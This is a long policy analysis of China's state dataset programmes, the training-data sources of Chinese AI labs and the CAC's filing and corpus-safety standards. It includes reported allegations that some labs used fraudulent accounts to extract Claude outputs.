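| Tackle annotation bottlenecks | Combine automated labelling with expert work, continue city pilots and train more labellers |
| Improve quality and efficiency | Write standards, test datasets and have others accept the results |
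| Enable industrial applications | Use data from deployed models to improve them, and promote successful cases |
| Strengthen governance and services | Manage datasets from collection to audit and develop rules on rights and ethics |
| Unlock data value | Encourage customers to pay for data and explore pricing based on tokens |

The NDA wants key sectors to have datasets that have proved useful in real applications by the end of 2028. The published goals don't specify how many datasets there should be or how much they should improve a model, so officials will find it easy to declare success.

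The April draft, the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026, translated by CSET), was more specific about training. It called for pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and evaluation data, including text, video, sensor readings and point clouds (three-dimensional scans). Under the draft, companies that lead a supply chain would have opened datasets to the rest of their industry. It also proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright", which might have helped labs more than any single dataset. Trivium China's *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) describes the final version as a step back and suggests that the authorities are struggling with intellectual property in AI data.

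The draft covered 18 sectors, and the final version added social credit, the system of records on whether people and companies meet their obligations. Hoffman thinks the plan serves social control as well as economic growth, since better datasets could make the social credit and public security systems more effective. This part of the plan could greatly benefit a company that builds models for the police, but it has little to do with making a general-purpose model more capable.

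### What counts as a high-quality dataset

Technical standards issued by the national data standards committee in August 2025 define a high-quality dataset as a processed collection of data that developers can use directly to build and train AI models and that improves the models' performance. Hoffman reports that the committee looks for five qualities: large scale, robust security, "correct" viewpoint, good results and wide application.

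The committee's compliance indicators also exclude discriminatory and unlawful content, and content that violates "socialist core values", an official list of twelve values that includes patriotism and harmony. These exclusions don't affect data such as turbine vibration readings, but they may keep accurate, politically unwelcome accounts out of collections of news or history. A model trained only on such collections would then have gaps in its knowledge. A lab can fill some of these gaps with text from elsewhere, though it also has to satisfy the officials who review public AI services.

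The committee sorts datasets into three tiers:

| Tier | Typical sources | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Encyclopaedias and internet platforms | Low |
| Industry general knowledge | Academic papers, industry reports and official documents | Low |
| Industry professional knowledge | Organisations' internal business systems | High |

The professional tier contains the internal records that labs mostly lack. These records would add the most to a corpus, but they are also the hardest to release because the committee rates the tier as highly sensitive. The April plan covered only the two industry tiers and was not mainly concerned with general text for pre-training.

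### Labelling cities and robot data

Someone may have to label a factory photograph, for example by marking a cracked weld, before a model can learn from it. The *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025) made the labelling industry a subject of national policy. The NDRC issued the document, dated December 2024, with the NDA and the ministries for finance and employment.

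*国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个* (吴 and 刘, 2026) lists the seven pilot cities as Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. By June 2026 the cities employed about 140,000 people and had labelled more than 119 petabytes of data, up from 85 at the end of 2025 (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). In August the NDA added another 32 cities, according to MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026). In the April draft, the NDA had warned against cities copying each other and building the same low-grade facilities, which will be harder to prevent with 39 cities taking part.

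Officials also want labelling work to change. At a meeting in Xiamen in November, the NDA said that labelling was moving from simple tags towards labels for each step of a process, with experts closely involved (邱, 2026, *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设*). For example, an engineer might mark where a model's fault diagnosis went wrong instead of just rejecting the answer. Developers can use such judgements in post-training, but a large workforce that draws boxes around cars cannot easily supply them.

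Robot data also requires people, both to create the recordings and to label them. China has state-funded robot training centres for this work. A worker can remotely steer a robot through a task such as folding a shirt while cameras and sensors record the robot's view and movements. A developer then trains a model to predict the next movement from the images and sensor readings. Failed attempts can also be useful if someone labels the mistake.

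A list of datasets wanted in Beijing, *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), suggests what data developers lack. It begins with data for robots and for world models, which predict how a scene will change. One entry is for first-person video of hands handling objects, with the original sound and the whole task in view. Another calls for recordings from a robot gripper that combine depth, colour images, force, position and time, with errors labelled. A third allows remote-controlled or simulated movements but requires 99% labelling accuracy and blurred faces. It is unclear whether the state-funded centres meet these requirements.

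These recordings take up a lot of storage space. Suppose a centre runs 100 robots for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, and each robot has three cameras that record at five megabits per second. Each camera produces about 2.25 gigabytes an hour, so the centre would add about 1.35 petabytes of video a year.

### 120,000 datasets

The NDA's totals have grown quickly:

| Date | Datasets | Volume (petabytes) | Average per dataset (terabytes) |
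|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 35,000 | 400 | 11 |
| End of 2025 | 100,000 | 890 | 9 |
| March 2026 | 116,000 | 960 | 8 |
| June 2026 | 120,000 | 1,565 | 13 |
| August 2026 | 126,000 | 1,815 | 14 |

Hoffman gives the first count, and 高 (2025) gives the second in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*. The 2026 counts come from Xinhua's *National Data Administration* (2026), Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) and GDN Online (2026). Most of the counts are minimums, so the averages are approximate.

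Between March and June 2026, the number of datasets rose by about 3% and their volume by more than 60%. If all the extra data had come from the roughly 4,000 new datasets, they would have averaged about 150 terabytes each. Existing datasets probably grew as well, or officials may have changed what they counted. The NDA's published totals do not show which explanation is correct.

Very little of this volume can be text. A corpus of 36 trillion tokens is more than twice what the K2 Team used to pre-train its largest model, but at roughly four bytes a token it takes up only about 0.14 petabytes. The June total is about 11,000 times larger. If 1% of it were text, it would contain about 3,900 trillion tokens, hundreds of times the web text that the K2 Team graded. Nearly all of it must be images, video, scientific measurements and machine readings, including an unknown number of copies. If two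 cities each store the same ten petabytes of street video, the total may rise by twenty petabytes.

The number of datasets is not much more informative. A high-quality dataset must by definition improve a model, and the NDA now has a sensible way to check this. Testers inspect the data and then measure how a standard model performs with it. But 东方财富网's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12万个* (2026) reports that by late July they had tested just 12 datasets this way, or one in 10,000. Many builders have presumably run their own tests, but labs have no common results for comparing datasets.

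Narrower counts are far smaller. The NDA and 26 ministries chose 72 lead organisations in 2025 and gave them 140 dataset projects. Shandong, one of China's largest provinces, plans to have built only 50 high-quality datasets under its programme by the end of 2027. The national management platform, where suppliers publish their datasets, listed 1,433 at the end of June, about 1.2% of the official total. Some suppliers may be keeping good datasets private or may not have joined the platform yet, but labs can hardly use those datasets if they cannot find them.

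### Where the new supply helps

The case for obtaining this data is strongest in robotics. The web has plenty of video of people cooking, but hardly any of it records how hard they grip the knife. Liu Liehong, the head of the NDA, said in May 2026 that robots need training data covering sight, touch and sound, and the Beijing list suggests that developers are looking for such data. Similarly, a carmaker can record its own fleet, but data from other places and vehicles would give it more of the rare situations in which a driving model fails.

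A model that predicts how a material behaves needs precise measurements, including those from unpublished failed experiments. Public hospitals have the medical records developers need, but privacy rules and the preference for letting customers use data without seeing it may keep these records out of training. Manufacturing data could improve a model that finds faults in one kind of machine, but may not help in a factory with different equipment.

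There is less evidence that developers are using the data. The pilot cities' labelling had supported the development of 260 models by the end of 2025, but the NDA did not say which models or how much they improved. In August, 14 state-owned companies agreed to make more than six billion records available. A record could be an inspection report or a single meter reading, so it is hard to judge the value of the data from the number of records.

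General language pre-training probably gains least, because the dataset plan mostly concerns industry data, developers can already get much of the general tier, and most of the data by volume is not text. Scientific papers and official documents in good Chinese would still be useful, particularly with clear permission to copy them. At the Xiamen meeting, officials acknowledged that model companies now ask whether data is the right data and good enough, not just whether it exists.

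Frontier labs may find more use for government and industrial data in post-training. The April draft called for datasets on planning complex tasks, reasoning over many steps and making decisions, with experts to help label them. Real cases from an engineering firm or a hospital would clearly improve on the office tasks the K2 Team built from public files. A set of 100,000 such cases, each 10,000 tokens long, would take up about four gigabytes. The average dataset in the official count is more than 3,000 times that size, so officials who measure progress in petabytes would barely notice such a set.

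## Checking what Chinese labs actually train on

Chinese labs often publish technical reports with their models. DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax each describe their pre-training data in a 2026 report, and none of them mentions data from an exchange or a state programme. By itself, this is weak evidence that they don't use such data, because the descriptions are short and labs have good reasons to leave out their suppliers. The labs' finances and their accounts of post-training are more informative, and suggest that labs collect or generate most of their data. When they do pay for data, they seem to tend to pay people to write it.

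### Corpus sizes and named sources

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is known for capable models that are cheap to run. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Moonshot AI, also in Beijing, makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax is in Shanghai. Their technical reports include *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *GLM-5* (2026), *Kimi K2* (2025) and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

| Report | Training tokens (trillion) | Kinds of source |
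|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 32 for the smaller model, 33 for the larger | Web pages, code, mathematics, long documents |
| *GLM-5* | 28.5 | Web pages, code, books, papers |
| *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | 29.2 | Web pages, academic literature, books, code, questions and answers |
| *Kimi K2* | 15.5 | Web text, code, mathematics, general knowledge |

The MiniMax total is 19.9 trillion tokens from the main phase plus a budget of 9.3 trillion for a later phase with better and longer documents. Alibaba trained Qwen3, its 2025 general model, on about 36 trillion tokens. All these figures count the tokens a model processed, including repeats, so the labs may have far less distinct text.

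Zhipu gives the most detail. It took code from the major hosting platforms and from Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. New snapshots increased its stock of distinct code by 28%. It also trained a classifier on Wikipedia entries to find rare facts in otherwise mediocre web pages. Its mathematics and science text came from web pages, books and papers, but Zhipu does not say how it got the books. DeepSeek prioritized scientific papers and technical reports, and expanded its multilingual corpus to cover more knowledge from different cultures.

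The labs differ in how they handle model-written text. Zhipu tried to remove all of it from its mathematics and science data, then added synthetic records of agents performing tasks in mid-training. DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced web pages, which can degrade a model trained on them. Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax do not disclose what share of their training data is synthetic.

Moonshot is a useful case because its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came close to the best models of the time. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on another. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) credits part of the improvement to "refined training and data recipes". The company released the model's weights and much of its software, but according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*,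 it kept the datasets private and published only its method for collecting them.

### What silence can show

Other developers show how much a lab could disclose. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists each source with its size, the number of times the model was trained on it and its share of the training phase. A source of ten billion tokens used four times counts as 40 billion. The tables include sources the developers considered but rejected, so a reader can check whether a particular dataset was used. The K2 Team went further in *K2-Horizon* by releasing the data itself, including the 22-trillion-token corpus behind four of its six models.

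Chinese labs describe their training data in such broad categories that a purchase could easily go unnoticed. If DeepSeek had bought an archive of engineering reports in Shanghai, it could have described them as "long documents". A lab may also not mention a purchase in order to protect a supplier's confidentiality, keep competitors from approaching the same supplier or avoid a lawsuit.

If three labs don't mention buying data on an exchange in their reports, that is only weak evidence that they didn't buy any. As a rough calculation, suppose DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax had all bought exchange data, and each had a 20% chance of mentioning it. The chance that none would mention it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. For a reader who initially thought it equally likely that all three had bought such data or that none had, the lack of any mention would lower the chance that all three had from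 50% to about 34%.

Ten billion tokens would be a very large purchase of text, but only about 0.03% of DeepSeek's corpus. DeepSeek might well leave such a purchase out of a one-paragraph summary. The purchase would also be unlikely to make much difference to pre-training unless the text was exceptionally valuable or DeepSeek trained on it many times.

Outsiders can sometimes infer a lab's training data without its help. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) does this from a model's vocabulary, the fixed list of words and word fragments (tokens) that it reads and writes. Developers build this list from strings that are common in a sample of text, so an odd phrase with its own token suggests that the sample contained it many times. The method works for spam and gambling adverts but would probably miss a few thousand hospital records. A vocabulary can also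 reflect old data. DeepSeek kept nearly all of its previous model's vocabulary for V4, so V4's vocabulary is little evidence of what text the company has acquired since.

### What the labs told investors

When Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, investors could see costs that technical reports leave out. Computing is clearly the largest concern. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Zhipu lost $329 million in the first half of 2025 on revenue of $27.3 million because of high development costs, especially for computing power. The company was raising roughly HK$5 billion (about $640 million) and planned to spend about 70% of it on general-purpose models over three years. Zhipu's listed company, Knowledge Atlas, later described its business as a "marathon of computing power, data, and intelligence", so it also considers data important.

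MiniMax's purchases of cloud computing from Alibaba grew from $40,000 in 2022 to $58.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to iTiger's *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. The 2025 figure equaled about a third of the $180.3 million MiniMax spent on research and development in those nine months. Some of the computing may have served customers rather than training, but MiniMax attributed the growth of its operating costs in earlier years mainly to cloud services for training, not to buying data.

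MiniMax also warned investors that it might lack some of the necessary consents for text, images, video and audio in its training data. A court could order it to pay damages, or to remove the material and retrain its models. The company knew that other AI companies were signing licences with rights holders, but said it might not find suitable partners in time. It would have had less reason to give these warnings if it had already bought most of its data with clear rights, although lawyers tend to include every conceivable risk in documents for investors.

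One of the risks had already materialised in September 2025, when Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California over Hailuo AI, its video generator. They accuse the company of copying and displaying well-known characters. Statutory damages could reach $75 million, based on a maximum of $150,000 for each of about 500 registered works. That is more than MiniMax paid Alibaba for computing in those nine months, and about 50,000 times the award in the earlier Ultraman case in China. Foreign lawsuits may therefore give a lab with customers abroad a much stronger reason to license data than anything in Chinese law so far.

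### The price of a token

The cost of computing also limits what a lab can sensibly pay for ordinary text. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites an estimate of $5.576 million for training the base model behind DeepSeek R1, excluding earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek trained that model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the cost was about 38 cents per million tokens. The larger V4 model uses 49 billion parameters for each token, compared with 37 billion for R1. If the cost rises in proportion, processing a million tokens would cost about 50 cents.

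A million tokens is about ten novels. Training the larger model on one novel takes five cents of computing, so even at one dollar per novel, the text would cost 20 times as much as the computing. Total research costs are many times higher than one training run, so a rich lab could pay more. But it would have to believe the purchased text was much better than what it could scrape or generate for almost nothing.

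Labs may have more reason to buy small datasets. A lab could commission 100,000 expert answers at $50 each for $5 million. That is nearly the price of R1's base training run, but the answers might improve the model on the tasks that customers pay for. An exchange that wants frontier labs as customers would therefore do better to offer expert work than bulk text.

### Public code as a training ground

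Software is the best example of how labs avoid buying data. MiniMax built a large set of programming exercises from GitHub, the American site where programmers publish code. It started with pull requests (proposed changes to a program, usually with an explanation) from projects whose licences allow reuse, and kept those that the projects had accepted and that came with relevant tests. It then used AI agents to build a working copy of each program in a sandbox.

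For a bug fix, MiniMax looks for tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, which show that the bug is gone, and tests that pass both before and after, which show that the fix broke nothing else. The model in training receives the faulty program and tries to repair it. It earns a reward only if both kinds of test pass, so nobody needs to read its answer.

MiniMax can then turn one pull request into several exercises by adding more bugs, combining neighbouring changes into a longer job, or asking the model to write the test instead of the fix. Zhipu built more than 10,000 environments from real software problems. In its reasoning training, the model attempts each problem 32 times. At that rate, one pass through 10,000 problems would produce 320,000 attempts, each of which the lab can use to improve the model.

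The method works only where a program can check whether the model succeeded. For building whole apps, MiniMax has engineers write task templates, guidance for the model and a marking scheme. Another AI agent then opens the finished app, clicks the buttons and checks whether everything works and looks professional. Zhipu commissions mathematics and science problems from outside annotation companies, and has experts write example answers so that its chatbot sounds less formulaic.

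These are direct purchases of human work, made off-exchange like most trade in China's data market. They match the shift towards expert labelling that the NDA wants, so its pilot cities could become suppliers. Zhipu does not name its annotation companies, and there is no sign that it found them through a public programme.

### Models that write data and teach other models

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba turns web pages into exercises. A larger Qwen model takes documents from Common Crawl, an American web archive, and writes several questions and answers about each one. Every question has to make sense without the document, and later questions require more reasoning. The model may decline if a page is too poor or confused, which reduces invented facts. Alibaba therefore used this archive and a model it already owned instead of a dataset it might otherwise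 have had to buy.

DeepSeek uses its own models as teachers in post-training. It trains more than ten specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then transfers their skills to a single model through on-policy distillation. The final model (the student) writes an answer. At each point in the answer, DeepSeek compares the probabilities that the student and the specialist give to every possible next token, and adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's. The quantity that it minimises is:

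L = w₁ · D(student ‖ teacher₁) + w₂ · D(student ‖ teacher₂) + …

Each w is the weight given to one teacher, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If only two next words are possible, and the student assigns them 60% and 40% while the teacher assigns them 90% and 10%, D is about 0.31. D is zero when their probabilities match.

Moonshot seems to work in a similar way. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on its technical report, the company trained nine specialist models for different fields and levels of effort, then used them together to train the final model. This still requires data, because the lab needs problems to train the specialists on. But a lab with good problems and enough computing power can produce its own demonstrations.

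### Data from a platform's own users

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could also train on what people write, buy and watch on their platforms. This substitute is the hardest to assess from outside because the companies disclose so little. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's staff find that Chinese companies value records of millions of transactions as a competitive advantage, because more activity leads to better decisions, which attract more activity.

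Even a platform company may prefer to generate data. Alibaba has a large cloud business with many programmers among its customers, but it used synthetic tasks to make Qwen3-Coder-Next better suited to programmers' actual work. Real conversations contain private information and commercial secrets, and many end without any record of whether the answer was right, whereas a synthetic task comes with a test. Customer conversations could still show a lab which tasks to create, and the lab need not mention this in a report.

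### Learning from competitors' models

Zhipu openly describes using American models to choose mathematics and science problems for training GLM-5. It kept problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models could solve. It calls these stronger models "teacher models" and gives GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro as examples. Zhipu needs to know only whether the stronger model solved a problem, which is much less than copying its answers, but it is still using a competitor's model to decide what to train on.

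American labs accuse Chinese companies of going much further. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to evade OpenAI's restrictions and extract outputs from its models.

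DeepSeek answered an earlier form of this accusation in 2025, during peer review of its R1 paper at the journal *Nature*. It told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had learned from the web, which already contained plenty of text by other companies' models. That reply covers one model and predates the 2026 allegations. Defenders of the Chinese labs argue that distillation is common in the industry, and that American companies trained on other people's work without asking. The second argument may be fair as a complaint about double standards, but it does not show whether the accounts existed.

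DeepSeek's published distillation method cannot explain these exchanges, because it needs the teacher model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. A company can get these from specialist models it runs itself, but customers of a closed model normally receive only the text. A lab can still train on that text directly, or use the stronger model to grade answers from the lab's own model.

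The reported number of exchanges is small for pre-training but large for post-training. If exchanges average 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them contain 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.1% of DeepSeek's pre-training total and about a tenth of the demonstrations that the K2 Team used to finish its largest model. DeepSeek's alleged share would be only 0.3 billion tokens, so the accusation matters much more for MiniMax than for DeepSeek.

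Anthropic can see which accounts sent the requests but not what a lab later trained on, so its evidence for access is stronger than its evidence for the effect on any particular model. If the allegations are broadly right, they help explain why labs show so little interest in exchanges. Buying 32 billion tokens would cost $480,000 at the $15 per million output tokens that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3. Few sellers on an exchange could offer millions of worked answers, in any field and on demand, for that price.

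### Testing whether an exchange made a difference

Economists often study a policy like this with difference-in-differences, which means comparing changes at firms in cities that opened an exchange with changes at firms in cities that did not. If productivity rose by 12% in the first group and 9% in the second, they attribute the three-percentage-point difference to the exchange. That inference is convincing only if productivity would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the exchange.

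That assumption is doubtful for China's data exchanges. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen already had more technology companies than most cities, and local governments often introduce subsidies, computing centres and open data portals around the time an exchange opens. Companies in cities without an exchange can also buy from one elsewhere, which makes the comparison group less useful. Researchers can remove some of these problems by matching similar cities and checking trends from before the opening, but they still cannot easily separate the effect of the exchange from the effects of a city's other support for its data industry.

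The method is even less suited to frontier models. The main developers discussed here are all in Beijing, Shanghai or Hangzhou, and all three cities have exchanges. Moonshot and MiniMax had no models before Beijing and Shanghai opened their exchanges in 2021, so there is no earlier period to compare. Common outcome measures such as patents, productivity and digital investment would not help either, because a bank that buys a credit index may become more productive without anyone training a model.

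Records of individual purchases would be much better evidence. An exchange could publish the number of sales to AI developers, how much data they received as files, and whether the contracts allowed training. Listed labs could report spending on data separately from computing and staff. If a lab's data spending rose after its city reformed its exchange, while spending at similar labs elsewhere did not, that would be a reason to look for a connection.

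To find out whether purchased data improved a model, a lab would have to train two small models that differ only in that data. MiniMax compares designs this way, using models trained on 500 billion tokens. To test a dataset of repair reports at that scale, a lab could use the reports to replace 1% of one model's usual corpus, or five billion tokens, and then test both models on new faults and general questions. It should repeat the experiment, because two training runs can differ by chance. It should also train a version on synthetic repair reports, since a lab that can generate equally useful text has no reason to pay for real reports. The NDA's dataset tests could provide this evidence if testers published the results and included models like the ones labs actually build.

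### How far the reforms reach each kind of model

The reforms have very probably had little effect so far on pre-training for general language models. The labs with the best documentation rely on web pages, public code, books and papers, and buying data in bulk makes little economic sense compared with using these sources. The reforms may have affected post-training, because even a small expert dataset can be valuable. However, the known purchases came from private annotation companies, and synthetic tasks meet much of the same need. A single well-documented purchase of medical or engineering cases would change this judgement for post-training, though hardly for pre-training.

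The effect on multimodal models is probably also small, but it has more room to grow. Images and video have clearer owners than most web text, and foreign lawsuits give labs a reason to seek licences. Moonshot found in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that mixing a modest share of images into pre-training from an early stage worked better than adding them late. A seller would therefore have to deliver before the main run begins, which is difficult if checks and negotiations take months. Independent labs, which have no video platform of their own, would benefit most from an open market.

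The reforms are most likely in robotics to add data that developers could not get otherwise. Language models cannot generate the missing records of touch and movement, so the state-funded training centres and JD's exchange address a real shortage. The added data could plausibly improve robots, but robot companies are also collecting and simulating movements themselves, and no published comparison shows that a robot trained on the public centres' data does better than one trained on a company's own.

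Industry-specific models probably benefit already, mostly without an exchange. Zhipu installs models on customers' own computers so that customers can adapt the models to sensitive data without sending it away. A bank or factory that does this doesn't need to buy data, and its records improve its own copy of the model rather than the next general GLM. The Commission's staff expect data commercialisation to grow most outside the traditional internet industries, because companies there have less reason to hoard their data. They also describe a system in Wuhan that uses public traffic data to improve drug deliveries, which shows that such data can be useful without entering a training corpus.

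## Passing government review, and what the state learns about a model

Chinese labs tell the public little about what they train on, but they must tell the government more. Before a lab offers a chatbot to people in mainland China, it normally has to complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The standards for this filing cover both the training data and the model's answers. The data reforms have also added registers and sales records that officials can consult.

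### Who has to file

The requirement comes from the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services, which cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to that public. Under Article 17, a service needs a security assessment and a filing if it could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as 解 and 赵 (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. A provider could hardly argue that a general-purpose chatbot falls outside this category.

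In practice there are two filings, one for the algorithm and one for the model. A Guangzhou government guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents for the algorithm filing: a letter of commitment, an account of how the company manages algorithm security, a self-assessment, and the text for publication. The provider submits them within ten working days of starting the service. Under the national rules on recommendation algorithms, officials have 30 working days to process a complete set.

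The model filing is more demanding. The lab applies through the local cyberspace office, and the provincial office passes the application to the national CAC. A company that only calls a filed model through an interface registers with the local office instead, which is easier. If a law firm built a contract assistant on a model that DeepSeek had filed, the firm would have to register the assistant and display the model's name and filing number where users can see them.

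By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and local offices had registered 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services at the end of 2025, including 446 added that year. The total therefore grew by 497 in the first ten months of 2026, or about 50 a month, compared with 37 a month in 2025. The agency's announcement omits rejections and processing times, so these totals don't show how hard it is to complete the filing.

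The list also reveals little about how models change. In September and October the CAC recorded 133 new filings but only one change to an existing entry, although labs update their models much more often. Some labs may file a new version as a new service, and others may treat an upgrade as covered by the old filing.

Skipping the filing is risky for a consumer product. In July 2023 a leading app store announced it was removing nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked the required licence, as 解 and 赵 report. Enforcement has since become more active. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the CAC began a national campaign in April 2026 against missing filings, poor management of training data and other problems. In June it opened a platform where the public can report violations.

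### Requirements for the corpus

Three national standards took effect on 1 November 2025. The main one, GB/T 45654, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and is available in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). GB/T 45652 adds detail on training data and GB/T 45674 on annotation. "GB/T" means that a standard is recommended, and so voluntary. But the drafters wrote GB/T 45654 partly to support filing, and Legal 500 notes that regulators widely refer to recommended standards when they judge compliance. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped to draft GB/T 45654, alongside a research institute of the police ministry, so the labs had some say in its requirements.

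A lab must check a sample from each source, such as a web domain, data supplier or open dataset, before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the lab may not use that source. That term covers 29 risks in four groups: violations of socialist core values (from inciting subversion to pornography), discrimination, commercial violations, and violations of other people's rights. A foreign newspaper would fail if reviewers thought that one article in 15 harmed China's national image.

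Copyright infringement is also one of the 29 risks. A library of pirated books should therefore fail immediately, even though Chinese courts have not decided whether training on a work infringes copyright.

The standards also require records, which depend on how the lab got the data:

| Kind of data | What the lab has to keep |
|---|---|
| Web pages it collected | The address of each site and page, and the time of collection |
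| Open datasets | Evidence that it followed the licence or had permission |
| Data from a supplier or partner | The dataset's name, the contract, the supplier's commitments on source, quality and safety, and the lab's own review of them |
| What users type | The user's authorisation and identifier, and the name of the service |
| Text from another AI service, for fine-tuning | The provider, version, date and an identifier for the data |

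The lab must respect robots.txt files and may not use purchased data if the supplier cannot back up its commitments. It must also let users opt out of training, in no more than four clicks if the option is in a menu.

The last row could embarrass some labs. If Anthropic is right that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax trained on Claude's answers, and the labs kept proper records, an inspector in China could find Anthropic listed as the provider. A lab that used fraudulent accounts would have good reason to leave this out of its records.

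Some requirements are hard to apply to web data. Under GB/T 45652, each type of data (such as images, or text in one language) needs at least two sources, and each source must make up at least 1% of the total. Read literally, this allows at most 100 sources of Chinese text, whereas a crawl may cover ten million domains. An assessor is also supposed to check at least 10% of the source assessments by hand, which for that crawl would be a million records. A lab could avoid both problems by treating a large archive such as Common Crawl as one source. But the 5% limit would then apply to the archive's average, and a few very bad sites would not change the result.

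Labs that use foreign data, including data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion within the same batch. The standards give no percentage, so models trained mainly on English text could pass, but reviewers decide what is reasonable.

The test for personal information is unexpectedly strict. Assessors draw at least 4,000 items from the whole corpus, and any personal information in them must be covered by the person's consent or another legal basis. If one item in 1,000 failed, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 2% chance of passing (0.999 to the power of 4,000). The Supreme People's Court's September opinions help because they accept reasonable training on information that people have made public.

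Labs must train and test the people who label data, and nobody may review their own work. When labelling data to teach the model a skill, the lab must check a sample of each batch, redo the batch if it finds mistakes and discard it if it finds illegal content. When the data is meant to teach safe behaviour, a reviewer must approve every item.

It is unclear how strictly officials apply these rules. CSET, which translated GB/T 45654, doubts that the stricter requirements are enforceable while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

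### A sampling example

Suppose a lab has filtered its text corpus down to five billion documents. The standard's reference method has two checks, and the corpus must pass both:

| Check | Minimum sample | Share that must be acceptable | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4,000 documents | 96% | 160 |
| By software | 10% of the corpus, or 500 million documents | 98% | 10 million |

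The human reviewers find 150 problem documents, so 96.25% are acceptable and the corpus passes the manual check. The software, which uses keywords and classifiers, flags 12 million, leaving 97.6% acceptable, so the corpus fails overall. The lab would have to filter it again and repeat the checks. GB/T 45654 would require a separate sample for any images in the corpus. That standard puts the pass thresholds in an appendix for reference, but GB/T 45652 repeats them in its main text.

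A sample of 4,000 is large enough to measure common problems well. If 3% of the documents are unacceptable, the corpus will almost always pass the human check. If 5% are, it will pass only about once in 500 attempts. A 3% failure rate still leaves 150 million problem documents in the corpus, so a model may be trained on forbidden material even if its corpus passes.

The check is almost useless for finding rare material. Suppose 10,000 of the five billion documents explain how to attack a power grid. The human reviewers would have about a 0.8% chance of seeing even one. The software would sample about 1,000 of them, but it would flag them only if someone had built it to look for such material. Even then, 1,000 failures would hardly affect the result.

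### Testing the model's answers

The lab must also build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which are the 29 above plus inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, whether people or software judge them.

Another test covers refusals. Testers draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. With 300 of each, it must refuse at least 285 of the first group and no more than 15 of the second. The second group includes questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a lab cannot pass by making its model avoid every sensitive subject. The lab also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly.

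Officials and outside assessors can use the same methods, so they can learn where a lab says its data came from, what its contracts cover, how it instructs its labellers and how its model handles politics. That is much more than the labs publish in their technical reports. But under the standard, the lab keeps the records for inspection, and the data requirements do not oblige it to hand over the corpus or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A court that orders a developer to explain a suspicious output may learn more about that model's training than the CAC did when it approved the service.

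### What the data reforms record

The data reforms give officials other sources of information, mostly about datasets rather than models.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Property register | Who claims which rights in a dataset, where it came from, its size, form, period and restrictions | Whether anyone trained on it, and who has licensed a copy |
| Exchange records | Buyer, seller, product and contract terms | Private sales that nobody registered, and what the buyer did with the data |
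| National Dataset Management Service Platform | Which datasets suppliers have published and how good they are | Datasets that suppliers keep to themselves, and the corpora that labs assemble |

Entries in the property register are brief. On its application form, the NDA suggests at most 40 characters for a dataset's name and 400 for its description. The national system stores the main details, while the registration body keeps the supporting documents. Applicants may add a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the data, which could help an investigator recognise a copy on someone else's servers.

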